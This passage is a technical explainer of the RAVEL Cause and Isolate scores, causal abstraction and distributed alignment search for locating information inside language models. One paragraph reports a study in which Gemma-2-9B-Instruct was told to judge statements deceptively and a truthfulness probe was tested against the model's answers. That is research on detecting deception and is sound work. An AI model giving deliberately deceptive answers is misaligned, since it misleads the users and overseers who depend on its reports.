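# Cause and Isolate scores: using causal abstraction to judge edits inside language models

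## Judging an edit inside a language model

The Cause and Isolate scores measure how well a researcher has located a piece of information inside a language model, a neural network that predicts how a text continues. For example, a researcher might want to know where the model stores the continent of a city, and whether its answers depend on what is stored there. To find out, the researcher overwrites some of the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer and observes the output. The Cause score is the share of these edits that change the property under study to the intended value. The Isolate score is the share that leave the other properties unchanged. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced both scores in *RAVEL*, a benchmark for methods of finding such information.

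Most of the difficulty in defining the "intended value" is deciding what the network should output after a researcher has edited it. For both scores, the standard comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a small, readable algorithm correctly describes a large, opaque system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks through algorithms people can follow.

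### Activations and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer and one token position. Huang and colleagues ran their tests on Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each.

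The layers pass information to one another through the residual stream, the running activation vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

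One vector can carry several pieces of information at once because layers can write them into different subspaces. A subspace is the set of all positions reachable by moving along a few chosen directions. An activation can move within one subspace without changing its position in any direction at right angles to it, just as a ship can change its latitude and hold its longitude. The chosen directions need not line up with single entries in the list of 4,096 numbers, which is partly why inspecting the entries one at a time reveals so little.

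### Information that is present but unused

Researchers usually find out what an activation contains by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the activation as input and predicts some property of the text. Probes are often very accurate. Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations that Llama2-7B computes at the last token of a city's name, and it predicted the right continent for 96% of cities absent from its training data.

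That result shows that the continent is decodable, meaning a classifier can recover it from the activation. It doesn't show whether the network uses that information. The probe is trained separately from the network and may rely on a pattern that no later layer uses.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe could decode a property and how much deleting that property hurt word prediction. They tested six grammatical or semantic properties in BERT, an older model that predicts words from the context on both sides. For each property, they trained a linear classifier, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no new linear classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. Deleting fine-grained parts of speech,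 which a probe had decoded with 89.5% accuracy, cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Deleting equally many random directions cut it to 56.5%, so a good part of the damage came from the number of directions removed. The beginnings and ends of phrases were almost as easy to decode, at 85.1% and 83.1%, but deleting them did not reduce word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2% and 94.3%.

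Deleting phrase boundaries did lower BERT's accuracy by about a point when Elazar and colleagues hid the word it had to predict, as happens in its training. They also made these deletions late in the network, so "unused" here means only unused from that point on. An earlier layer may already have used the boundaries.

Newer models show the same gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements deceptively and studied a probe for truthfulness in the model. They broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to reconstruct each activation from a few of many possible features. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped the model's True/False answer on 6% of statements. Removing features that also ranked high for the model's own output flipped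 it on 13% to 27%, depending on how many they removed. The gap is perhaps starkest in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), where a linear probe recovered the right answer from the final layer with 73.9% accuracy on trials that a language model had answered wrongly.

Testing a claim about what a network uses requires an intervention. If a researcher deletes something and the output gets worse, they learn that it was important, but not much about what it was. Replacing one value with another allows a more specific prediction, because the output should change in a particular way.

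### One interchange intervention

The standard replacement experiment is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. It needs two prompts, a base input that the network answers during the edit and a source input that the replacement comes from. In Huang and colleagues' example, the base input is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source input is "Tokyo is a large city".

The researcher first runs the network on the source input and records the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" at one chosen layer. Huang and colleagues chose layer 16, halfway up the network, for questions about cities. Next the researcher runs the base input up to the same layer and takes the activation at the last token of "Paris". The researcher hypothesizes that a particular subspace of the activation holds the continent, and so replaces the part of the Paris activation in that subspace with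 the corresponding part of the Tokyo activation, leaving the rest unchanged. The upper layers then run as usual on the patched activation, and the researcher notes which token the network predicts. The network's weights never change, so the edit lasts for a single run.

If the edit changes the prediction from "Europe" to "Asia", this is evidence that the subspace encodes the continent and that the upper layers use it. The evidence is stronger because the source prompt, "Tokyo is a large city", contains no question about continents. The edit therefore cannot have copied an answer the network was already preparing to give, and whatever led to "Asia" was present at the word "Tokyo" without a question to prompt it.

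The replacement comes from a real run so that it is a value the network does compute. Huang and colleagues note that no input ever produces most of the 4,096-number vectors a researcher could write into the residual stream, and that a network's response to them may reveal little about how it ordinarily works. Even with an interchange intervention, the patched vector as a whole, part Paris and part Tokyo, may be unlike any that arises naturally.

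### Which output shows that the edit worked?

The researcher derives the expected answer to the Paris prompt, "Asia", from a table of cities and continents and a theory of what the swapped part contains. The network cannot supply this answer, since its own unedited answer is "Europe", and no text describes a Paris with Tokyo's continent. How far anyone can trust the test depends on the source of the expected answer.

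In a board game it comes from the rules. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games of Othello. In Othello, a player flips the opponent's discs by trapping them between two of the player's own. The training data contained only move sequences, without the board or the rules. The trained network still proposed a legal next move more than 99.9% of the time, and probes could recover the state of the board from its activations.

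To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe reported a position with one tile changed. They then took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves in the changed position, and counted each illegal move included and each legal move missing as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. For positions that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The training data could not have included these positions, but a short program can still list their legal moves from the rules of Othello.

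Later work simplified the edit and still checked the output against the game's rules. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Using that encoding, they flipped a disc by adding a single vector at each layer, and errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, repeated such edits on networks trained on several variants of the game, including one in which trapped discs vanish instead of flipping. Each variant has explicit rules for legal moves and for updating the board, so the correct output after an edit can again be computed.

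Researchers still disagree about how much of Othello-GPT's play depends on this internal board. Nanda and colleagues themselves found that late in the game the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than it computes the full board, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes may overstate how sound such a world model is. This dispute is about how the network works, so both sides can still agree on which moves are legal on the edited board.

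Ordinary text has no such rulebook. Suppose a researcher patches Tokyo's continent into the word "Paris" halfway through a travel diary. The next sentence might mention a longer flight home, or the Seine might disappear from the diary. One can defend several continuations, and no program lists the acceptable ones. Li and colleagues left natural language as an open question, and it is still unresolved. Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that methods in this line of work get the expected answer by running an algorithm the investigator wrote beforehand, so they are limited to behaviors that somebody can write an algorithm for.

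RAVEL stays within that limit by restricting the text to short test prompts that each require one attribute of one entity, such as the language of a city. A table of facts can then replace the rulebook.

### Two demands on one edit

This narrower test can miss an edit's side effects. In Othello, a single comparison checks everything, because the full set of legal moves includes those the edit should change and those it should leave alone. A prompt about the continent of Paris checks only the continent, so if the network outputs "Asia", the edit may have changed just the continent or turned Paris into Tokyo altogether.

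Huang and colleagues therefore repeat the same edit on other prompts about the same city. After the swap, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". If it answers "Japanese", the edit has changed more than the target attribute. The edit must give the target attribute the source city's value, which the Cause score measures, and leave every other attribute with the base city's value, which the Isolate score measures.

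The second demand depends on which attributes the benchmark treats as independent. A city's country usually determines its continent. Yet when an edit to the country attribute puts Paris in Japan, the benchmark still counts "Europe" as the correct continent. A network that also moved Paris to Asia would be more consistent about geography, but its answer would be marked wrong. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be impossible to separate fully, and they treat such a failure as information about how the network organizes its knowledge.

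Their results on held-out cities include an edit that meets the second demand and fails the first. The target was the continent, and the method looked for the subspace whose removal would make the continent hardest for a linear classifier to recover. After the swap, the model kept the base city's answer to questions about other attributes 89.4% of the time, but when asked about the continent, it gave the source city's continent only 21.0% of the time. The edit left other attributes mostly unchanged because it had little effect overall, and an edit that changed nothing would satisfy the second demand perfectly. This is another example of the gap between information that can be decoded and information the model uses, since a probe could recover the continent for 96% of new cities, though from a lower layer than the one edited here.

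An edit aimed at the country failed in the opposite way. It used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace by gradient descent, in a version trained only to change the target. After the edit, the model output the source city's country for 83.8% of questions about the country, but it kept the base city's answer for only 30.1% of questions about other attributes. A researcher who had tested only countries would have reported a success and missed that the edit also changed most of the model's outputs about the city's language, time zone and coordinates.

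## Theory: how a causal model defines the Cause and Isolate scores

In causal abstraction, a researcher makes each edit in both the network and an algorithm simple enough to run by hand. The algorithm's output is the correct answer, and the network passes if its output matches.

### Causal models and interventions

Geiger and colleagues treat both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the possible values of each variable, and a rule for each that computes its value from the values of other variables. The inputs are the variables that depend on no others, and the outputs are the variables that no others depend on. If the dependencies contain no loops, the inputs determine the values of all the other variables.

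The worked example is an algorithm that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if only one matches. From the four input shapes, it computes two intermediate variables, "first pair matches" and "second pair matches", and then checks whether they are equal. On the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, "first pair matches" is True and "second pair matches" is False, so the output is False.

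An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves every other rule in place. If we set "first pair matches" to False in this example, both intermediate variables are then False, so they are equal and the output becomes True, although the four shapes have not changed.

An interchange intervention takes the fixed value from a source input, such as square, triangle, triangle, triangle. The first pair in this input doesn't match, so copying "first pair matches" from the source run into the base run sets it to False, as above. The algorithm outputs False on both the base and source inputs, but True after the intervention. A network that still gave its base answer, or gave its source answer, would therefore fail this test.

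### Aligning a network with an algorithm

In a neural network, the variables are the individual numbers in the activations, and the weights define the rules. The algorithm has far fewer variables than the network, so a researcher needs an alignment between them. An alignment assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own group of network variables and a function that maps the numbers in that group to a value of the algorithm's variable. Network variables that belong to no group are left out of the comparison.

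To represent a city's continent, the researcher ignores every direction of the activation outside one subspace, treats the position within that subspace as a single variable, and sorts the possible positions into six continents. The variable can be built from directions because the theory lets the researcher rotate the activation first. A rotation loses no information, and the researcher can undo it after the edit. Distributed alignment search is one way to find a suitable rotation. Researchers have to limit the kinds of translation they allow between the model and the algorithm, because otherwise almost any algorithm can be made to fit.

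Geiger and colleagues construct this part of the translation from the network's own runs, so nobody has to list by hand which positions mean "Asia". When the network processes "Tokyo is a large city", the algorithm assigns Asia to Tokyo, so whatever position the subspace has in that run counts as Asia. The translation therefore covers only positions that some input produces, which means that an interchange intervention has a counterpart in the algorithm but an arbitrary overwrite does not. If two inputs put the subspace in the same position while the algorithm gives them different continents, no consistent translation exists and the alignment is wrong.

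With an alignment in place, there are two ways to get from an intervention on the network to a result in the algorithm's terms. One can intervene on the network, run it, and translate the outcome. Or one can translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm, and run that. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if both routes give the same result for every intervention that the alignment covers:

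$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_{i})\big)=\mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the low-level causal model (the network) and $\mathcal{H}$ is the high-level causal model (the algorithm). The intervention on the network is $i$, and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm. "Solve" stands for the values of all variables after the model runs, and $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's.

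Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call this kind of consistency the fundamental rule of abstraction and show that several rival definitions are special cases of it. They also report that the field has no consensus on which definition suits which situation. Constructive abstraction only requires the results of interventions to agree. Lorenz and Tull introduce a stricter version that also requires each rule of the high-level causal model to correspond to a specific piece of the low-level one.

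The shape-matching task has few enough inputs to check the equation in every case. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand to implement the algorithm. Three shapes and four positions give 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of a base and a source input for swapping one intermediate variable, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two source inputs for swapping both. They used code to confirm that the network and the algorithm agreed in every case.

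A language model won't pass a test like that. It has too many possible inputs to try them all, and it gets some facts wrong even when nobody edits it. In practice, researchers need a score for how often the two routes agree.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level causal model give the same output. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods that includes part of RAVEL, compute it for one variable at a time. With $b$ for the base input and $s$ for the source input, the formula is:

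$$\mathrm{IIA}(X)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,s)\in\mathcal{D}}\mathbb{1}\Big[\mathcal{N}_{\Pi_X\leftarrow\mathrm{Get}(\mathcal{N}(s),\Pi_X)}(b)=\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow\mathrm{Get}(\mathcal{H}(s),X)}(b)\Big]$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the test set of base–source pairs, and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of pairs in it.
- $X$ is the variable under test, such as the continent. $\mathrm{Get}(\mathcal{H}(s),X)$ is the value of $X$ when the high-level causal model $\mathcal{H}$ runs on the source input. The arrow means "fix at this value".
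- The whole right-hand side is therefore the high-level causal model's output on the base input after the swap. This is the counterfactual label.
- $\mathcal{N}$ is the network, and $\Pi_X$ is the part of its activations that the alignment assigns to $X$. The left-hand side is the network's output on the base input after the matching swap.
- $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 if they differ.

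If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so IIA equals ordinary accuracy, which is how often the unedited network agrees with the algorithm.

IIA is a weaker test than constructive abstraction. It compares only the final outputs, on a sample of pairs, and averages the results. An alignment that always fails on the same 5% of inputs therefore still scores 95%. Geiger and colleagues mention earlier work that used the largest disagreement instead of the average, so one bad case was enough to reject a hypothesis.

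The score also covers only one variable. As Mueller and colleagues point out, it measures how well that variable matches the aligned part of the network, but doesn't test the rest of the high-level causal model. Part of a network could match the continent variable well even if the network computes languages in a way the algorithm doesn't describe.

The researcher has to choose which pairs belong in $\mathcal{D}$, because the definition doesn't specify them. Geiger and colleagues write this choice as a probability distribution over interventions. For questions about cities, the choice can determine which of two edits looks better.

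### A causal model of questions about cities

Mueller and colleagues wrote out a high-level causal model for three attributes of a city. In plain words, it works like this:

```
entity     = the city named in the text
query      = the attribute the question is about
continent  = the continent of the entity
country    = the country of the entity
language   = the language of the entity
output     = whichever of the three attributes the query selects
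```

The entity determines the values of all three attribute variables, and the question only selects which of them to output. The causal model looks up the fact that Paris is in Europe and doesn't describe how the network obtains it.

For the base input "Paris is in the continent of", the entity is Paris and the query is the continent. The attribute variables have the values Europe, France and French, and the output is "Europe". The source input "Tokyo is a large city" contains no query, but its attribute variables still have the values Asia, Japan and Japanese.

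Now swap the continent. The continent variable becomes Asia, while the entity is still Paris, the country is still France, the language is still French, and the query still selects the continent. The output is "Asia". With the base input "People in Paris speak", the same swap still sets the continent to Asia, but the query selects the language and the output is "French". Repeating this for each attribute gives nine counterfactual labels:

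| Edited attribute | Question about the continent | Question about the country | Question about the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | **Asia** | France | French |
| Country | Europe | **Japan** | French |
| Language | Europe | France | **Japanese** |

Tokyo's values appear only on the diagonal, where the question is about the edited attribute. Huang and colleagues had already stated the rule for these labels without writing out a causal model. The label is the source entity's value if the question is about the edited attribute, and the base entity's value otherwise. The label for a Paris in Japan is still "Europe" because the causal model is assumed to have no link from country to continent, though a different model could include one.

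The labels stay the same if the source input is itself a question, such as "People in Tokyo speak". Swapping the continent still takes only Asia from the source run, because the query is a separate variable and keeps its base value. Mueller and colleagues use questions for half of their source inputs, each asking about an attribute other than the one in the base input. The other half are Wikipedia sentences that mention the city. When the source is a question, an edit that carries over too much can also carry over that question and produce an answer that appears nowhere in the relevant row of the table.

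### Two scores from one table

The Cause score of an edit is its IIA on the diagonal, and the Isolate score is its average IIA on the rest of the row. To write this as formulas, let $E$ be the base entity and $E'$ the source entity, and let $A_E$ be the value of attribute $A$ for entity $E$. Let $x_A$ be a question about attribute $A$ of the base entity, and $x'$ a source input that mentions $E'$. Let $\mathrm{II}_A(x,x')$ be the network's answer to $x$ after a swap of the part that is supposed to hold $A$. With $k$ attributes in total:

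$$\mathrm{Cause}(A)=\Pr\big[\mathrm{II}_A(x_A,x')=A_{E'}\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A)=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Pr\big[\mathrm{II}_A(x_B,x')=B_{E}\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{Cause}(A)+\mathrm{Iso}(A)\big]$$

$\Pr$ is the share of test cases in which the equation in brackets holds. Huang and colleagues use six attributes for cities (the three above plus latitude, longitude and time zone), so one attribute counts towards Cause and the other five towards Isolate. They calculate the Isolate result for each attribute separately before averaging, so each attribute has equal weight however many test questions it has. To get a single figure for a method, they average its Disentangle scores over all attributes of each entity type, then over RAVEL's five entity types.

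One might ask why they don't simply pool all the questions and report one IIA. If a share $q$ of the questions is about the edited attribute, and the rest are spread evenly over the others, the pooled score is

$$\mathrm{IIA}=q\cdot\mathrm{Cause}+(1-q)\cdot\mathrm{Iso}.$$

So the pooled score depends on $q$, which has nothing to do with the network or the edit. Take Huang and colleagues' two lopsided edits again: the continent edit, with a Cause score of 21.0% and an Isolate score of 89.4%, and the country edit, with 83.8% and 30.1%. The formula gives these pooled scores:

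| Share of questions about the edited attribute | Continent edit | Country edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 (every attribute equally often) | 78.0% | 39.1% |
| 1 in 2 | 55.2% | 57.0% |
| 9 in 10 | 27.8% | 78.4% |

The continent edit looks twice as good as the country edit on one mix of questions and about a third as good on another. A researcher could therefore make either edit look better by choosing the test set.

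Mueller and colleagues fix the mix at one half, which gives the edited attribute as much weight as all the others together. Their IIA for cities is therefore built like a Disentangle score and isn't comparable with a Cause score. Fixing the mix makes methods comparable, but pooling still loses information. A pooled 57% could come from the lopsided country edit or from an edit that scores 57% on both Cause and Isolate.

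### What trivial edits score

Some edits can be made without knowing anything about the network, and their approximate scores follow from the definitions alone. Let $a$ be the unedited network's accuracy on the test questions, and suppose for now that the base and source entities never share a value.

If an edit changes nothing, the network still gives the base entity's value whenever it answered correctly before the edit, so the Isolate score is $a$. It doesn't give the source entity's value, so the Cause score is about 0. The Disentangle score is then $a/2$, which is close to 50% for a network that answers nearly every question correctly.

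A full swap replaces all of the network's information about the base entity. In the ideal case, the network then answers every question as if it were about Tokyo, so the Cause score is $a$, the Isolate score is about 0, and the Disentangle score is again $a/2$.

The value of $a$ depends on how the benchmark selects its questions. For each entity type, Huang and colleagues ranked the entities by how accurately Llama2-7B answered questions about them, ranked the question templates in the same way, and kept the best of each. For cities, this left 800 of 3,552 entities and 90 of 150 templates. Some wrong answers remain because they selected whole entities and templates instead of single answers. Accuracy on the selected questions is 97.1% for cities and between 94.3% and 96.4% for the other entity types. An edit that changes nothing should therefore score about 94% to 97% on Isolate and about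 47% to 49% on Disentangle.

Two of the edits in Huang and colleagues' results come very close to these extremes. One targeted the size of physical objects and used differential binary masking, a method that learns which entries of the activation to swap. The other targeted the past tense of verbs and swapped the activation along its principal components, the directions in which activations vary most.

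| Edit | Cause | Isolate | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (arithmetic, $a$ = 97%) | 0% | 97% | 48.5% |
| Ideal full swap (arithmetic, $a$ = 97%) | 97% | 0% | 48.5% |
| Masking, size of objects (measured) | 2.0% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Principal components, past tense (measured) | 95.3% | 4.6% | 50.0% |

The Disentangle score alone does not distinguish the masking edit, which did almost nothing, from the principal-components edit, which replaced almost everything about the verb. The Isolate score of 98.0% is above the 94.3% average accuracy for physical objects, so the average is only a rough guide to how high a single edit can score.

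Mueller and colleagues filter more strictly. They remove every example in which the network answers the base or the source input wrongly, which raises $a$ to 100% and puts both trivial edits at 50%. On the unfiltered questions, Gemma-2 2B was right only 70.5% of the time and Llama-3.1 8B only 66.5%. Without the filter, an edit that changes nothing would score about 35% on Gemma and 33% on Llama, and part of any difference between networks would reflect how much geography they know. With the filter, however, the scores describe only facts that the network gets right.

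The assumption that entities never share a value does not always hold. Paris and Rome are both in Europe, so a swap between them leaves the correct continent unchanged, and an edit that does nothing is scored as having caused it. The formula for Cause does not exclude such pairs. If a researcher drew pairs at random and all six continents were equally common, a sixth of the pairs would share a continent, and the fraction would be higher if some continents were more common than others. For latitude and longitude, Huang and colleagues accept any answer within two degrees of the true value, which allows more coincidental matches.

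In RAVEL, how often paired inputs share a value seems to vary by attribute. Object size has only four values, so random pairs would agree at least a quarter of the time. But the masking edit's Cause score for size was 2.0%, so few of the tested pairs can have shared a size. For texture, which is either hard or soft, the same method had an Isolate score of 97.7% and a Cause score of 30.0%. That 30.0% could come from shared values or from real changes, and scoring the unedited network on the same pairs would show which.

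Shared values might also explain an odd result from Mueller and colleagues. When they swapped the whole activation, the scores averaged 45% to 53% across layers, close to the 50% expected from the arithmetic. For the continent, however, the best layer reached 62% in both networks. An edit that did nothing would also score 62% if 24% of the pairs shared a continent.

Real full swaps can also score below the ideal one. Huang and colleagues replaced the entire activation at the last token of the entity's name and got an overall Disentangle score of 40.5% on new entities and 39.5% on new question templates. By the arithmetic above, leaving the network alone would have scored about 48%. One likely reason is that a single activation doesn't hold everything about the entity. Huang and colleagues caution that attributes may be spread over several tokens or layers. The network's answers would then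 depend partly on the old entity and partly on the new one.

An edit can do badly on both scores. Suppose someone swaps the whole activation at the last token of the prompt, in the last layer, where the network is about to output its answer. If the base input is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source input is "People in Tokyo speak", the network outputs "Japanese". That is wrong whichever attribute the edit targeted, so both scores are close to 0. Mueller and colleagues found that full swaps performed poorly at the last token in later layers.

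A Disentangle score can therefore fall below 50%, and a score of 50% does not mean that an edit is halfway to success. An edit that makes an ideal full swap with probability $p$ on each question, and otherwise changes nothing, has a Cause score of $pa$ and an Isolate score of $(1-p)a$. The Disentangle score is their average, which is $a/2$ for any $p$, or 48.6% for RAVEL's cities. The country edit's 57.0% is about eight points higher, and the continent edit's 55.2% is about seven points higher.

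## Experiments on tasks with a known algorithm

Causal abstraction is easiest to test on a task that a short program can solve. The program gives a counterfactual label for any pair of inputs, so researchers can generate as many test cases as they need. They must then find where the network encodes each variable of the program. Researchers used to do this by trying one group of neurons (single entries of the activation) after another. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent instead. Huang and colleagues later ran DAS on RAVEL.

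### How distributed alignment search works

DAS looks for a rotation of the activation that gives a variable a few coordinates of its own. The researcher chooses a layer, a token position and the number of coordinates, $k$, that the variable may occupy. Each training step then goes like this:

1. Run the network on a source input and a base input, and record the activations $h_s$ and $h_b$ at the chosen place.
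2. Multiply both activations by a rotation matrix $R$.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation.
4. Rotate the result back and run the remaining layers on it.
5. Compare the output with the counterfactual label, and adjust $R$ so that the label becomes more probable.

Steps 2 to 4 produce the patched activation

$$\tilde h=R^{-1}\big[(I-P_k)\,R\,h_b+P_k\,R\,h_s\big],$$

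where $P_k$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and $I$ keeps all of them. If $y^{*}_{b,s}$ is the counterfactual label for a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, the loss that gradient descent reduces is

$$\mathcal{L}(R)=-\sum_{(b,s)}\log p_{\mathcal N}\big(y^{*}_{b,s}\mid b,\;h_b\leftarrow\tilde h\big).$$

This is the cross-entropy loss. It is zero when the patched network gives every label probability 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall. The loss changes smoothly with $R$, which gradient descent requires, whereas IIA only counts matches, so a tiny change in $R$ usually leaves it unchanged. Training changes only $R$, not the network or the algorithm.

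Unlike a probe, DAS learns only from the network's output after a swap, so a subspace that later layers don't use cannot lower the loss.

Gradient descent also makes the search feasible. Geiger and colleagues estimated that trying every group of 32 neurons in one 768-neuron activation would take about 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds. DAS took 1,105 seconds, or about 18 minutes.

### A network that computes "and"

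Geiger and colleagues illustrate the rotation with a network small enough to check by hand. The task is to output True if two inputs are both true. The high-level causal model copies the inputs into two variables, $V_1$ and $V_2$, and outputs True if both are true. The network has two neurons, and it outputs True when $O$ is above zero:

$$H_1=x_1\cos 20^\circ-x_2\sin 20^\circ,\qquad H_2=x_1\sin 20^\circ+x_2\cos 20^\circ,\qquad O=H_1+H_2-1.8$$

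| Input ($x_1$, $x_2$) | $H_1$ | $H_2$ | $O$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

The network answers all four inputs correctly. Suppose that $H_1$ holds $V_1$ and $H_2$ holds $V_2$, and that we swap $V_1$ with (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source input. In the causal model, $V_1$ becomes true and $V_2$ stays true, so the label is True. In the network, $H_1$ becomes 0.60 and $H_2$ stays at 0.94, so $O$ is −0.26 and the network outputs False.

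Swapping $H_1$ gives the right output for the other 15 combinations of base and source, so the IIA is 94%, but this one failure rules out constructive abstraction under this alignment.

The mismatch comes from the choice of coordinates. The weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates equal to $x_1$ and $x_2$. In these coordinates the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), and undoing the change of coordinates gives $H_1$ = 0.60 and $H_2$ = 1.28. The output is now True, as it should be, and every other pair passes too. The angle is easy to read off the weights in this example, but DAS has to learn the rotation in a trained network with hundreds of neurons.

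### Hierarchical equality

The first experiment used the shape-matching problem, also known as hierarchical equality, but with learned weights instead of weights set by hand. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on 1.92 million examples in which random vectors represented the objects. The network reached 100% accuracy, including on objects not in its training data.

They then compared three high-level causal models. One computes whether each pair matches and compares the two results. Another computes only whether the left pair matches and leaves everything else to the final step. The last just stores the first object. All three solve the task, so the network's ordinary answers can't tell them apart, but they predict different outputs after a swap. For a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight coordinates per variable, DAS reached these IIA scores:

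| Variables in the causal model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Left equality only | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

Half the labels were True and half were False, so chance is 50%. In layer 1, the network perfectly matches the model with both equalities. The 90% for the left equality is consistent with this, since a network that computes both equalities also computes the left one. A brute-force search over groups of neurons got no higher than 60% for the model with both equalities, so a researcher who used only that search might have concluded that the network had learned something else.

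These results are the best of three runs, scored on the data that DAS trained on, which could make the method look better than it is. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found the same drop across layers on held-out data, although the drop disappeared with non-linear alignments.

A subspace with a perfect score for "left pair matches" could hold whether the two objects match, or it could hold the objects themselves, with later layers computing whether they match. To test this, Geiger and colleagues froze the rotation they had found for the left equality and trained a second rotation inside its subspace to isolate the identity of the first object. The IIA stayed at 50% to 51%. As far as a rotation can detect, the subspace holds whether the objects match but not the identity of the first object.

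### Word-level entailment

The same check gave the opposite result on a language task. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. For example, if a man is talking to someone in a taxi, he is talking to someone in a car. Negation reverses the direction of the implication, since people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments.

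The causal model has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. It outputs the relation between the words, reversed if there is a negation. DAS searched the activation at a special token BERT uses for classification. At layer 9, with 256 coordinates for each variable, the IIA was 100%. When Geiger and colleagues replaced the learned rotation with the closest alignment to individual neurons, the IIA fell to 51%.

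They then trained a second rotation inside the entailment subspace to find the identity of one of the words, and it reached an IIA of 97% to 98%. So the subspace held the two words, such as "taxi" and "car", rather than the fact that one entails the other.

The swap produces a perfect score because it replaces both of the base input's words with the source input's words. The later layers work out the relation from the source pair, so the output is the same as if the edit had swapped the relation itself. Any subspace that holds everything a variable depends on can pass the test for that variable. A perfect IIA therefore shows that the variable's influence on the output passes through the subspace, but the network may not have computed the variable yet.

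Because the subspace holds the words rather than only a yes or no, a researcher can change one word within it. For example, if the words are "dog" and "animal", replacing only "animal" with "poodle" should change the answer.

Ranking the causal models by score would not have revealed this, because a model that stored only the identity of one word reached 96% at best, below the 100% for entailment. The second rotation also has a limit. BERT gives one of two answers here, so the test detects a word's identity only to the extent that it affects entailment.

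Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) describe a more extreme case in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, to add three numbers, and tested a causal model whose only variable is the total. Its IIA was perfect at every layer, including the first four, where other tests indicated that the network had not yet added anything. They call this the trivial model because it does not specify how the network gets to the total. Causal models that specify an intermediate step, in which two of the numbers are added first, fit only partially in the middle layers.

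### Price comparisons in Alpaca

All of these networks were small, and each was trained or fine-tuned for the one task. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) later tried the approach on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters, without fine-tuning it. Alpaca's activations have 4,096 entries, so the rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries. Ordinary DAS would also need a separate training run for each value of $k$ the researcher wants to try.

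Wu and colleagues therefore developed Boundless DAS, which learns how many coordinates to swap. Each rotated coordinate $i$ gets a weight

$$m_i=\sigma\!\Big(\frac{i-b_1}{\beta}\Big)\,\sigma\!\Big(\frac{b_2-i}{\beta}\Big),$$

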